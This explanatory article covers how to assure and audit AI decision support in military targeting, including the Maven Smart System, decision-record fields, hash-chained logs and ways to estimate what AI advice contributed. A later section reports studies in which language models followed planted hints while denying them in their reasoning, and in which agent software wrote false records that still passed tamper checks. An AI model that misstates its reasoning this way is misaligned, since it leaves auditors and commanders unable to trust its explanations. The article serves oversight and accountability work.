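# Assurance and audit of AI decision support in military operations

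## What military AI decision support is, and what assurance and audit mean

A decision support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations for a decision they then make themselves. Armed forces use these systems, many of which now run on artificial intelligence (AI), to sort intelligence, nominate targets and compare courses of action. Assurance and audit are ways of checking whether military staffs are right to trust the software. Engineers, regulators and accountants developed both practices in other fields, usually to examine machines or financial records rather than the kind of advice that decision support systems give.

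### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program always returns the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. Developers of newer systems instead train a model on large volumes of data. The model tells a tank from a tractor using many numerical weights that nobody can read as a rule.

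Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems by function. Some describe, for instance by labelling vehicles in drone video. Others predict, such as where a column of troops will be by nightfall, or prescribe, such as by ranking the options for a strike. One product can do all three. The function affects how the output can be checked later. A vehicle label is right or wrong, and an analyst can score the troop forecast after nightfall. But a ranking of strike options has no correct answer to check it against, because nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out.

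An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that such a weapon need not contain AI; some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons differ from decision support systems in how their mistakes lead to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a threat can attack at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only when a person acts on it.

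Whether a system is decision support or an autonomous weapon can depend more on its settings than on its hardware. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system does. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes a similar closeness in the Maven Smart System, a US decision support platform. Parts of its underlying software can run with so much automation that, once an operator approves a target, the software completes the connection from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. This fits the definition of decision support because a person decides, even if only by tapping a screen. Regulation still relies on the distinction, as in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy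 in weapon systems.

### The targeting cycle

Most public argument about these systems concerns targeting, which means choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a statement of US doctrine, divides this work into six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) uses the same six. The phases overlap and repeat. Staffs work through them at length for planned targets and in shortened form for unexpected ones.

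The cycle begins with the commander's objectives and guidance, which set out the operation's purpose, its target priorities, and who may approve what. AI has little part in this yet. Blanchard and Bruun think its use for setting operational goals is still more aspiration than practice, although wargaming software may influence those goals indirectly.

The next phase is target development and prioritisation. Analysts study systems such as an adversary's air defences or fuel supply, pick out the important parts and open an electronic folder on each candidate target. Intelligence agencies can optionally vet candidates that are at high risk of being mischaracterised. Validation is a firmer check, in which a board or similar body confirms that the candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate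 no-strike list. Targets that pass validation can go on a ranked list for the commander. Armed forces reportedly already use AI to nominate and rank targets in this phase. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that work by correlation, flagging a person whose daily habits resemble those of people already under suspicion.

In capabilities analysis, staffs match weapons to targets and estimate the effects, including the likely harm to civilians and their property. Under the doctrine, no formula or casualty estimate may be the sole basis for deciding whether to authorise a strike or refer it to a higher authority. One American company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose munitions, and some commentators suggest that AI maps of critical infrastructure could improve damage estimates.

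The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft target list. Planners assign aircraft, artillery or other forces to the targets and issue orders, and software can propose and rank the pairings. During mission planning and execution, units must confirm that the target still matches the location and description in its folder. AI tools can help them track it. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. In combat assessment, the last phase, staffs judge what the strike did and whether to repeat it, sometimes using models that estimate damage from images. A single strike can therefore draw on machine advice from several phases, and the officer who approves it may see only the most recent piece.

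Similar software could do work that involves no target list. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using it to keep artillery supplied with ammunition. Planners now forecast demand, collect stock reports that have a reputation for gaps and errors, write an order and work out how to move the shells. They do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat. Under the proposal, software would keep a draft order current as the guns fire, and a commander would review and send it. The system does not exist yet. Its mistakes would be less visible than a wrong target, but a battery without shells limits what a commander can do the next day. Nadibaidze and colleagues likewise say that logistics software in general influences the use of force indirectly.

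### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System (MSS). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to run image recognition on drone video that analysts had no time to watch. By 2019 the footage totalled more than four million hours. "Maven" still refers to the wider programme, which includes the recognition models. MSS is the platform that displays their results, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir.

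*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is the fullest public description of the system. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. It combines feeds such as satellite images, drone video, radar and signals intelligence with the positions of friendly forces on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or batteries that might strike it. The user can compare these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the effects.

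Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users ask questions about the data in plain English and request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. In 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon moved to make its vendors remove Claude, and Anthropic went to court. Changing the model can change the advice even when the screen looks much the same, so anyone reviewing an old recommendation needs to know which model produced it.

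People act on the output at several points. Analysts review the labels, targeting staff build and nominate the targets, and a commander or delegate approves them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that MSS passes target information and fire orders to artillery units only after a human approves them.

Use of the platform has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the figure above 100,000 by September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command has it. The Pentagon's AI chief told Croxton that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (*Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

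CSIS credits MSS with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Another much-repeated figure comes from exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures measure speed and labour, not how many targets matched their descriptions in the target folders. Exercises are also easier than a war against an enemy who hides.

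### Assurance, testing, audit, investigation and accountability

An invented case helps to distinguish five related terms. A system like MSS labels a truck beside a warehouse as a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 87 per cent, and recommends a strike by a drone eight minutes away. An analyst confirms the label, a major validates the target, a colonel approves it, and the drone fires.

Testing means running a system on cases with known answers and counting the errors. Suppose a system meant to flag launchers is tested on 1,000 images, 100 of launchers and 900 of ordinary trucks. If it flags 90 of the launchers and 45 of the trucks, then 90 of its 135 flags are correct, or two in three.

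Assurance is justified confidence, built from evidence and argument, that a system is fit for a stated use. Test results are part of the evidence, but a system that tests well can still be unfit for a particular use. Suppose the command moves the system to a district where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are launchers. At the same error rates, it will flag 18 launchers and 49 ordinary trucks, so nearly three flags in four are now wrong, although the software has not changed. Whoever gives assurance must ask whether the system is good enough for this district, with these analysts working at this pace. Answering that requires evidence about training, workload and the age of the images as well as error rates.

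In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks records and practice against a stated standard. If the command requires a second analyst to watch the raw video before a target nomination is validated, the auditor samples last month's nominations and checks whether a second analyst did so each time. A nomination that identified a truck as a launcher can fail the audit even if the identification was correct, or pass even if the truck was carrying vegetables.

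An investigation starts from a particular event and tries to establish what happened and why. If the truck belonged to a grocer, investigators will want to know how old the image was, what the analyst could see at the time and why nobody caught the error. They may conclude that everyone followed the rules but the rules were bad. An auditor checking compliance with those rules would have no reason to report that.

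Accountability is the duty of a particular person or organisation to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. In the grocer's case it might fall on the analyst, the major or the colonel, or on whoever sent the system to a district it did not suit. An investigation can establish what happened without deciding which of them is accountable.

Public claims about military AI often cover only model performance, which is what testers measure. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven's image work, claimed the agency's models equal or surpass people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. That may well be true, but a commander would still not know whether a staff handling 1,000 targets a day will catch the errors that remain.

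### Automation bias and the trace of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. An analyst shows it by confirming the launcher label when the video clearly shows crates of vegetables, or by never looking at the truck across the road because the machine did not mark it.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI decision support can turn the human into a passive approver. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support", because using it assumes that the software helps, and they add that having a person in the process does not guarantee good judgement. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025), a legal study of Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023, disputes the common view that they merely augment human decisions without influencing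 them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He and the critics could both be right, since a person can make every final decision while the software largely determines which targets that person looks at.

It is hard to tell afterwards how much the advice influenced the decision, because advice takes effect only through a person's actions. In the case of the truck, the system's log shows a label and then an approval. Those entries would be the same whether the colonel had studied the video and agreed, had simply trusted the score, or would have struck anyway because a patrol had already reported a launcher there.

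Combat assessment can establish that the truck burned, but that result does not settle the matter either. Comparisons across a whole campaign are also hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when US forces brought AI into their targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. But a rise over time can also come from new orders or a different choice of targets. A month later, the colonel may not remember how much weight he gave the yellow box, and he may not have known at the time.

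## What a decision record must contain

A decision record is a structured account, made at the time, of what someone decided, on whose authority, on what information and with what machine advice. It combines an automatic log, entries people make themselves, and the reasons people give or models generate. If the colonel who approved the strike on the truck cannot say a month later how much the machine's label affected the decision, a reviewer has to rely on what people and software recorded that day.

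### Log, human entries and stated reasons

The system log automatically records a system's inputs, outputs and user actions. In the truck case, it might show that the screen displayed "rocket launcher, 87 per cent" at 14:02 and that someone using the colonel's account pressed "approve" at 14:09. The log can be very detailed because logging takes no effort from the staff, but it covers only what happens on the system. If the major described the drone video to the colonel by phone, the log does not include the call.

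Human entries cover information the software cannot capture, such as who had the authority to decide, what each person thought was beside the warehouse, and who disagreed. Armed forces kept records like this long before they had AI. US military police stations, for example, have kept a journal of numbered entries for each 24-hour period, signed by the officer on duty.

Stated reasons explain a decision or a recommendation. A colonel may write "launcher confirmed on video", and a language model may produce a paragraph on why it ranked a drone above artillery. Stated reasons are weaker evidence than a log or a signature because nobody else can observe the process they describe. They are still worth keeping, since a reviewer can compare them with the log. If the log shows that the colonel never opened the video, the reviewer can ask what the confirmation was based on.

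Even an approval can prove less than it seems to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented firm that uses an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, to send documents by email. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy requires an approval for each attachment, which must name the recipient and the file and be stored on a separate server. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the server holds no approval, which disproves the firm's claim. The paper adds that a proper approval would still not show what the approver understood.

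The same applies to a tap on a soldier's phone. An approval that names the vehicle, its location and the weapon cannot later be applied to a different truck. It still does not prove that the colonel noticed how old the image was.

### Ten fields and a sample record

The ten fields below combine items from several formats and proposals, most of them civilian. The entries are invented and continue the truck case.

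| Field | Sample entry | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and authority | 14:09: colonel approves a drone strike on one vehicle beside the warehouse, under the commander's delegation of 1 May. Reason: "Launcher confirmed on video." | Who decided, and did they have the authority? |
| Data shown, source and age | Satellite image taken at 11:41; live drone video from 14:03 | What could the staff see, and how old was it? |
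| Model and software version | Vehicle detector 4.2; map software 9.1; labels appear above 80 per cent confidence | Which software gave the advice, and has it changed since? |
| Prompt or query | 14:02, analyst: "Show launchers near the warehouse road" | What did the user ask for? |
| Output and stated confidence | Rocket launcher, 87 per cent; strike by a drone eight minutes away | What did the system recommend, and how sure did it appear? |
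| Alternatives and warnings | Cargo truck, 9 per cent; artillery also in range; warning that the image is over two hours old | What other options and cautions appeared on the screen? |
| What the user opened, and for how long | Analyst: image 40 seconds, video 19 seconds. Colonel: summary page 12 seconds, no video | Did the user look at the evidence? |
| Judgement before and after the advice | Analyst at 14:01: 40 per cent likely to be a launcher. At 14:05: 80 per cent | Did the advice change the user's mind? |
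| Dissent | 14:06, second analyst: "Load looks like crates. Ask for another pass." Major validates the target at 14:07 | Did anyone object, and what happened next? |
| Later outcome | 14:18: vehicle destroyed. 9 May: patrol reports a grocer's truck | Was the target what the staff believed it to be? |

The data field needs to record both when the satellite took the image and when the image reached the screen. An image that arrives at 14:00 can look fresh when it is more than two hours old. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask how a system's data were collected and how often they are updated. A record of provenance (where a piece of data came from, how old it is and what was done to it) lets a reviewer ask the same questions about a single strike.

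The version field guards against "version drift", the term Wei and Shu (2026) use in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* for supplier updates that alter the advice. They propose logging the choice of model, its version, the prompts, any rules that fired, human interventions and outcomes. They also warn that if only the supplier can see how a model works, the military may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or refused an answer. The field should also include settings, because the same model would have left the truck unlabelled if the command had raised the threshold for labels from 80 to 90 per cent.

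The query can also shape the answer. An analyst who asks the system to find launchers gets the vehicles that most resemble launchers, but an analyst who asks what is parked by the warehouse might get a list of trucks.

For the output, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) gives a civilian example of a completed record. Its proposed system for financial security teams flags an email that probably impersonates a client and requests a transfer of €184,000. The record gives a confidence of 0.71, cites the email, the alert and the client's usual writing style, and marks the case for human review. A single confidence figure is hard to judge, but auditors can test the figures across many records. If a system labelled 200 vehicles as launchers with about 87 per cent confidence and only 120 were launchers,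 it was overstating its confidence.

A recorded viewing time of 19 seconds shows only that the video window was open for that long. The analyst may have been studying the truck or talking to a colleague. A time of zero is more informative because it shows that the analyst did not watch the video on that screen.

The analyst must enter the first judgement before the label appears, because someone who has already seen "87 per cent" may misremember having thought so all along. In the sample, the analyst's estimate doubled after the advice. Pairs of judgements like this can also help to measure what the AI contributed.

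Staff papers already have a place for dissent. A decision paper format from MCIEAST, the US Marine Corps command for installations in the eastern United States, suggests optional paragraphs headed "Opposing Views" and "Other Staff Positions". If these paragraphs are optional, leaving them out could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked. Requiring staff to write "none" would at least show that someone considered the question.

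### Append-only storage and hash chains

The outcome of the strike becomes known days after the decision, when people may wish they had written something else. Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones. The patrol's report of 9 May goes in as a new entry, and the analyst's estimate of 80 per cent stays unchanged.

An administrator with enough access might still alter the files, but a hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a fixed-length number that software computes from data. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a very different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is meant to be impractical.

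*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do, gives a typical log design. Each row holds a sequence number, the hash of the previous row, and its own hash, computed from those two items and the row's content. To check the log, software repeats the calculations from the first row and reports the first mismatch.

As a simplified example, suppose the hash is the last three digits of 37 × (previous hash + row number + content).

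| Row | Content | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated confidence: 87 | 0 | 37 × (0 + 1 + 87) = 3,256 | 256 |
| 2 | Seconds of video viewed: 19 | 256 | 37 × (256 + 2 + 19) = 10,249 | 249 |
| 3 | Approval: 1 | 249 | 37 × (249 + 3 + 1) = 9,361 | 361 |

After the strike, someone changes the 19 seconds to 90. The calculation for row 2 now gives 876, which does not match the stored 249. If the culprit replaces 249 with 876, row 3 still holds 249 as the previous hash, so the two rows do not match. The culprit can fix that by recalculating row 3, whose hash becomes 560. The chain is then consistent, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But if another headquarters had recorded the original final hash of 361, comparing it with 560 would reveal the change.

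The outside copy is therefore essential. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about organisations that run their own append-only logs, since a reviewer still has to trust the operator. An outside copy also protects against deletion of the log's last entries. The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, accepts a chain with its last entries missing. In the toy example, someone could delete the approval in row 3, and rows 1 and 2 would still pass.

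A chain with an outside copy can show that nobody has altered the entries since they were written, but not that they were true when written. If the software counted 19 seconds while the analyst was looking at another screen, the chain preserves that misleading figure.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain would expose records that were false when written. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's record and made the agent's software write false records as it ran. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28. Records can also lose content without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with another widely used coding agent, the software rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the replies nor the fact that it had rejected them.

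Dai and colleagues found that comparing two separately written records was a better check. Their test environment kept its own ledger of the messages passing between the agent software and the model. Comparing this ledger with the other record caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. People reading a single record did much worse in a separate test of 115 records, each with one careful change. A majority of readers noticed 37 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10 per cent of the originals.

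Few systems keep a second record by default. Dai and colleagues examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. In targeting, the second record could be an artillery unit's log of the fire orders it received or a drone's mission log. Either log could reveal a strike missing from the decision support system's record, but would not show what the analyst was thinking.

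A second record matters most when a command wants to prove that it always followed a rule. Suppose a command says a second analyst watched the raw video for all 300 targets struck last month. One authentic case in which nobody did so would disprove the claim, but 300 correct entries would not prove it, because there may have been a 301st strike with no entry. Zhao and colleagues show formally that records written only by the party under audit are never enough to support such a claim, however well they are signed and chained. If the viewing log for one strike is lost, the auditor should mark that strike "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate failure.

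### The decision artifact test

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, ran an experiment that measured how much more a reviewer can learn from a full decision record than from an ordinary log. Chernov built software that chooses between ways of carrying out a request and saves a "decision artifact". This record is designed to hold the request, the versions of the rules, the circumstances at the time, the options considered, the chosen plan, the rejected options and the reasons for the choice.

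The test cases came from cloud computing, not the military, and used published rules that determine which programs may run on an organisation's servers. For each of ten rules, the rule library supplied one program that complied and one that did not. Chernov's software chose between the two, while the comparison system, an ordinary admission checker, accepted or rejected a single program. Chernov then asked which of six questions an auditor could answer from each record alone.

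| Question | Decision artifact | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option did it use? | Yes | No |
| What else did it consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each alternative? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive and check the decision? | Yes | No |

The artifact scored 6 out of 6 and the log scored 2. Much of the gap comes from the design of the two systems. An admission checker never receives the alternatives, so its log cannot list them. Chernov also wrote the questions and the artifact software. The result supports keeping rejected options in a record, but it does not show that a military log would improve as much.

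The most demanding question was whether a reviewer could re-derive the decision from the artifact alone. For each of the ten decisions, Chernov used only the artifact to find the highest-ranked option that had passed the rules, and confirmed that the software had chosen it. The method works because the software followed a fixed procedure. A reviewer could use it to check why a targeting system ranked a drone above artillery, but not why a colonel approved the strike.

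An artifact could also get a perfect score despite serious omissions. The one that Chernov prints in full scored 6 out of 6, although it contained nothing about the circumstances at the time, which Chernov's own definition requires. None of the six questions covers how old the data were or what any person thought, so a record of the truck strike could get full marks without showing that the satellite image was more than two hours old.

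### Military formats

There appears to be no published common military or NATO standard for recording machine-aided decisions, though one may exist in restricted documents. The closest published format comes from a prototype for the US Space Systems Command that assesses whether objects in orbit are hostile and recommends responses. *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab's Prototype Battle Management System* (Pratti, Bagchi and Latif, 2025) describes the prototype's seven subsystems, which use algorithms from more than 80 participants. The operator saw only the final recommendation.

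One solution is a standard header on every message that one algorithm sends to another. The header records the message's identity, time, data type, version, hash and data provider. It also lists the message's "parents", the data that went into it. In a published sample, a corrected observation of a satellite has two parents, the raw observation and a calibration service outside the system. A reviewer who doubts a recommendation can follow these links back to the step where an error entered.

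The header records the origin of the data well and could supply much of the data and version fields. It has no place for what the operator looked at, believed or disputed. It also works only if every algorithm uses the same message channel, and in early 2025 the developers were still connecting the algorithms to it. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper by some of the same developers, says that current battle management systems often lack ways to audit decisions.

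Civilian software has a similar gap. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) identifies more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. Some cover model outputs, others the rules applied or the links between systems, but none combines all of these with the information needed for oversight. Solozobov proposes a format that does, with a section for cases where a person overrides the machine. Zhao and colleagues found that two general standards for AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and a European counterpart, were unfinished in September 2026.

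Military policy and research documents endorse the general idea of keeping decision records. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), for example, includes logging and auditing in its principle of traceability. Requirements for specific systems are harder to find. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a hypothetical targeting system and found that the core rules require no dedicated document showing how a program will provide human oversight, although other policies call for it.

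NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has asked companies for tools that would extend the alliance's version of Maven. The call, *Decision Superiority for NATO warfighters* (2026), lists ten kinds of capability, including targeting support and help with lessons learned, but no decision record or audit log. In its example scenario, analysts do check where data came from. The platform may already keep such logs, so their absence from the call is weak evidence that the platform lacks them.

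A shared format would be especially useful in a coalition, where one country's system might label the truck and another country's officer might approve the strike. Wei and Shu argue that allies can use different models as long as their systems exchange provenance, audit logs and human approvals in compatible forms.

### Workload at high tempo

Staff may not have time to complete a ten-field record for every nomination. If they review 1,000 nominations a day and spend five minutes writing about each, the records would take about 83 hours of work a day, which few commanders would accept.

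But software can fill in most of the fields, and not every record needs the same detail. Solozobov proposes basic data for every decision, more context for a sample of those that cross a set threshold, and a full record for high-stakes decisions. If staff spend five minutes on each of the 100 strikes and 20 seconds on each of the other 900 nominations, the total falls to a little over 13 hours. This is still more than one person's working day, but a small part of the effort behind 100 strikes.

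Fatouros and colleagues send high-impact, irreversible or low-confidence actions to human review. A command that used low confidence alone to decide which decisions need a full record would keep the least detail on the system's most confident mistakes, such as a grocer's truck misidentified with 87 per cent confidence. Treating every strike as irreversible avoids this. Keeping full records for a random sample of rejected nominations would also help, because a launcher that staff wrongly dismiss can kill people.

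### Reasons written for the auditor

People who know that an auditor will read their reasons may write what the auditor wants to see. Staff who have learned that "Launcher confirmed on video" causes no trouble could paste it into every record. Dai and colleagues use the courtroom term "hearsay" for a record that only its writer vouches for, and the term also applies to a colonel's written justification.

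Short, specific entries made before the advice or the outcome is known are harder to tailor than longer accounts written afterwards, and a reviewer can check them against other evidence. An analyst's estimate of 40 per cent, recorded at 14:01, is more useful than a polished paragraph written after the strike. Reviewers can also compare records with one another. If 90 of 100 approvals contain the same sentence, the repetition suggests that staff gave some of them carelessly, though it may not show which ones.

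### Explanations written by models

A decision record that gives a language model's own explanation as the reason for its recommendation may be wrong, however fluent the explanation is. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, but these explanations are often unfaithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers added text hinting at a particular answer. The models shifted towards that answer without mentioning the hint, and some reasoning models wrote that they had seen no hint even though they had used it.

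If an analyst's query to a targeting system mentions that the commander expects launchers near a warehouse, the model might lean towards "launcher" but mention only the vehicle's shape in its explanation. The explanation would then look like independent confirmation of what the commander already believed.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect depended heavily on the task, so a good result on one kind of question is weak evidence about another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes a more favourable view, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness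 tests, so buyers cannot easily settle the matter from developers' reports.

One common way to explain an image-recognition model is to train a simpler model to imitate it and then explain the simpler model. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper on transparency in military AI, stresses that such explanations are approximations.

The explanation still belongs in the record if the colonel read it, because it may have influenced the decision. It should go in the output field as something the machine produced, not as the reason for the strike. To find out whether the commander's expectation changed the label, an investigator can rerun the same model without the sentence in the query that expressed it. That is possible only if the record contains the exact query, the data and the model version, and someone has kept a working copy of the model.

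### Logs as a security risk

A complete set of decision records would show an enemy what a force can see, how old its images are and how quickly it reacts. An enemy who learned that labels appear only above 80 per cent confidence could test disguises until launchers scored below that level. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a military system works could show attackers how to poison its data or interfere with it. Secrecy protects against this but also makes outside checks difficult.

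Designers can reduce the exposure and still keep the record. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence where possible instead of copying it into each entry, so a stolen log would point to the satellite image without containing it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging AI agents, encrypts the content of entries by default and lets the operator disclose one event at a time. Investigators could then read the entries about the truck without seeing the rest of the day's operations.

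An organisation can also remove sensitive content from old records. In *aiAuthZ*, the system erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Deleting whole rows is riskier. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an organisation that does so must either keep enough hashes to check the remaining chain or accept a date before which it can no longer check anything.

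Each of these protections makes the investigator's work harder. A reference is useless if someone has deleted the image it points to, and an erased entry shows that the colonel made a decision at 14:09 but not what was on the screen. A command that may have to answer for a strike years later needs to keep the image, the video and the decryption keys for at least as long as the log.

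## How to measure what the AI contributed

The contribution of an AI system is the difference between what people decided, or what resulted, with the system and what would have happened without it. Because the counterfactual case, the one without the system, never took place, someone has to estimate it. Even a full record of the truck strike, for example, cannot show what the colonel would have done if the label "rocket launcher" had never appeared.

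In one hypothetical case, an AI system marks a grocer's truck as a target and a colonel orders a strike on it. The system's label contributed nothing if the colonel would have ordered the strike anyway. But if nobody had noticed the truck before the system marked it, the entire strike is attributable to the system, and its contribution was harmful.

Anyone who claims that the AI contributed something also has to specify the baseline without it. That baseline could be the same analysts with the same video and the same few minutes, or a much larger staff working by phone and email. The estimated contribution can differ greatly depending on which baseline is used.

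### Accuracy, speed, decision quality and outcome

Public claims about military AI often fail to distinguish four measures. Model accuracy is how often the system's own output is right on cases with known answers. Speed is how long a decision takes, or how many decisions a staff makes in an hour. Decision quality is how often the people using the system decide correctly on the information available to them. Operational outcome is what follows, such as launchers destroyed, civilians killed or rocket fire stopped. A colonel can make a good decision and still get a bad outcome if the missile misses its target.

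An AI system's accuracy can be a poor guide to what it contributed. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes the project's first deployment, in Somalia. The special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, so it contributed nothing, regardless of its accuracy. They later found some use for it, although more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

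Time saved at one step may not make the whole decision faster. A system that proposes a strike in ten seconds instead of ten minutes saves little if the legal review takes an hour.

Better decisions can also come with worse outcomes if a fast system leads people to make many more of them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If the software cut the share of wrong decisions from 25 to 18 per cent, their number would still rise from 25 to 3,285 a year. Shereshevsky's own concern is that even correct, lawful strikes at this pace could cause far more destruction than armed forces could in the past.

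### A worked example with 200 cases

Suppose a command assembles 200 images of vehicles and knows which are launchers. The staff first judge each image without the AI and record an answer. They then see the AI's label and may change their answer. The staff's first answers are right in 150 cases, and the AI's labels are right in 160.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff right at first | 125 | 25 | 150 |
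| Staff wrong at first | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The AI and the staff agree in 140 of the 200 cases, so the advice can change the result only in the other 60. It can help in the 35 cases where the AI is right and the staff are wrong, and do harm in the 25 where the staff are right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the staff accept the AI's answer in 24 of the 35 cases and 10 of the 25. The number of cases they get right rises from 150 to 150 + 24 − 10 = 164, a net gain of 14, and their success rate rises from 75 to 82 per cent.

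Nobody could have predicted this result from the AI's accuracy. Replacing the staff with the AI would have gained 10 cases, and a staff who always recognised the better answer would have reached 185. A different staff using the same software might accept only 12 of the helpful corrections and 15 of the harmful ones, finishing on 147, three fewer than without the AI. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) make a similar point about aviation in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, where they write that safety is "not an intrinsic property" of an AI system because it depends on the people, procedures and conditions around it.

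The gain is also based on only 34 changed answers. If the advice were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur about once in 40 tests. That is fairly good evidence of a benefit, but another test would be worth running.

So far, the count weights all errors equally. Most people would consider a wrongful strike, such as the one on the grocer's truck, worse than a missed target. Suppose the staff's 50 original errors were 40 missed launchers and 10 wrongful strikes, and the advice changed them as follows.

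| | Staff alone | Errors corrected | Errors added | Staff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | 40 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrongful strikes | 10 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| All errors | 50 | 24 | 10 | 36 |

The AI halved the number of missed targets, a reduction of 20, but added six wrongful strikes. If one wrongful strike counts as much as *w* missed targets, the net benefit is 20 − 6*w*. This is 14 with equal weights and 2 if a wrongful strike counts three times as much. If it counts five times as much, the result is a net loss of 10. The net benefit becomes negative when *w* exceeds about 3.3.

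No statistical method can determine how much weight to give each kind of error. A command should choose the weights before seeing the results, since otherwise it can pick whichever ones favour the system. Some people would refuse to trade one kind of error for the other, and for them the rise from 10 wrongful strikes to 16 would be reason enough to reject the system. Publishing the counts for both kinds of error lets readers apply their own standard.

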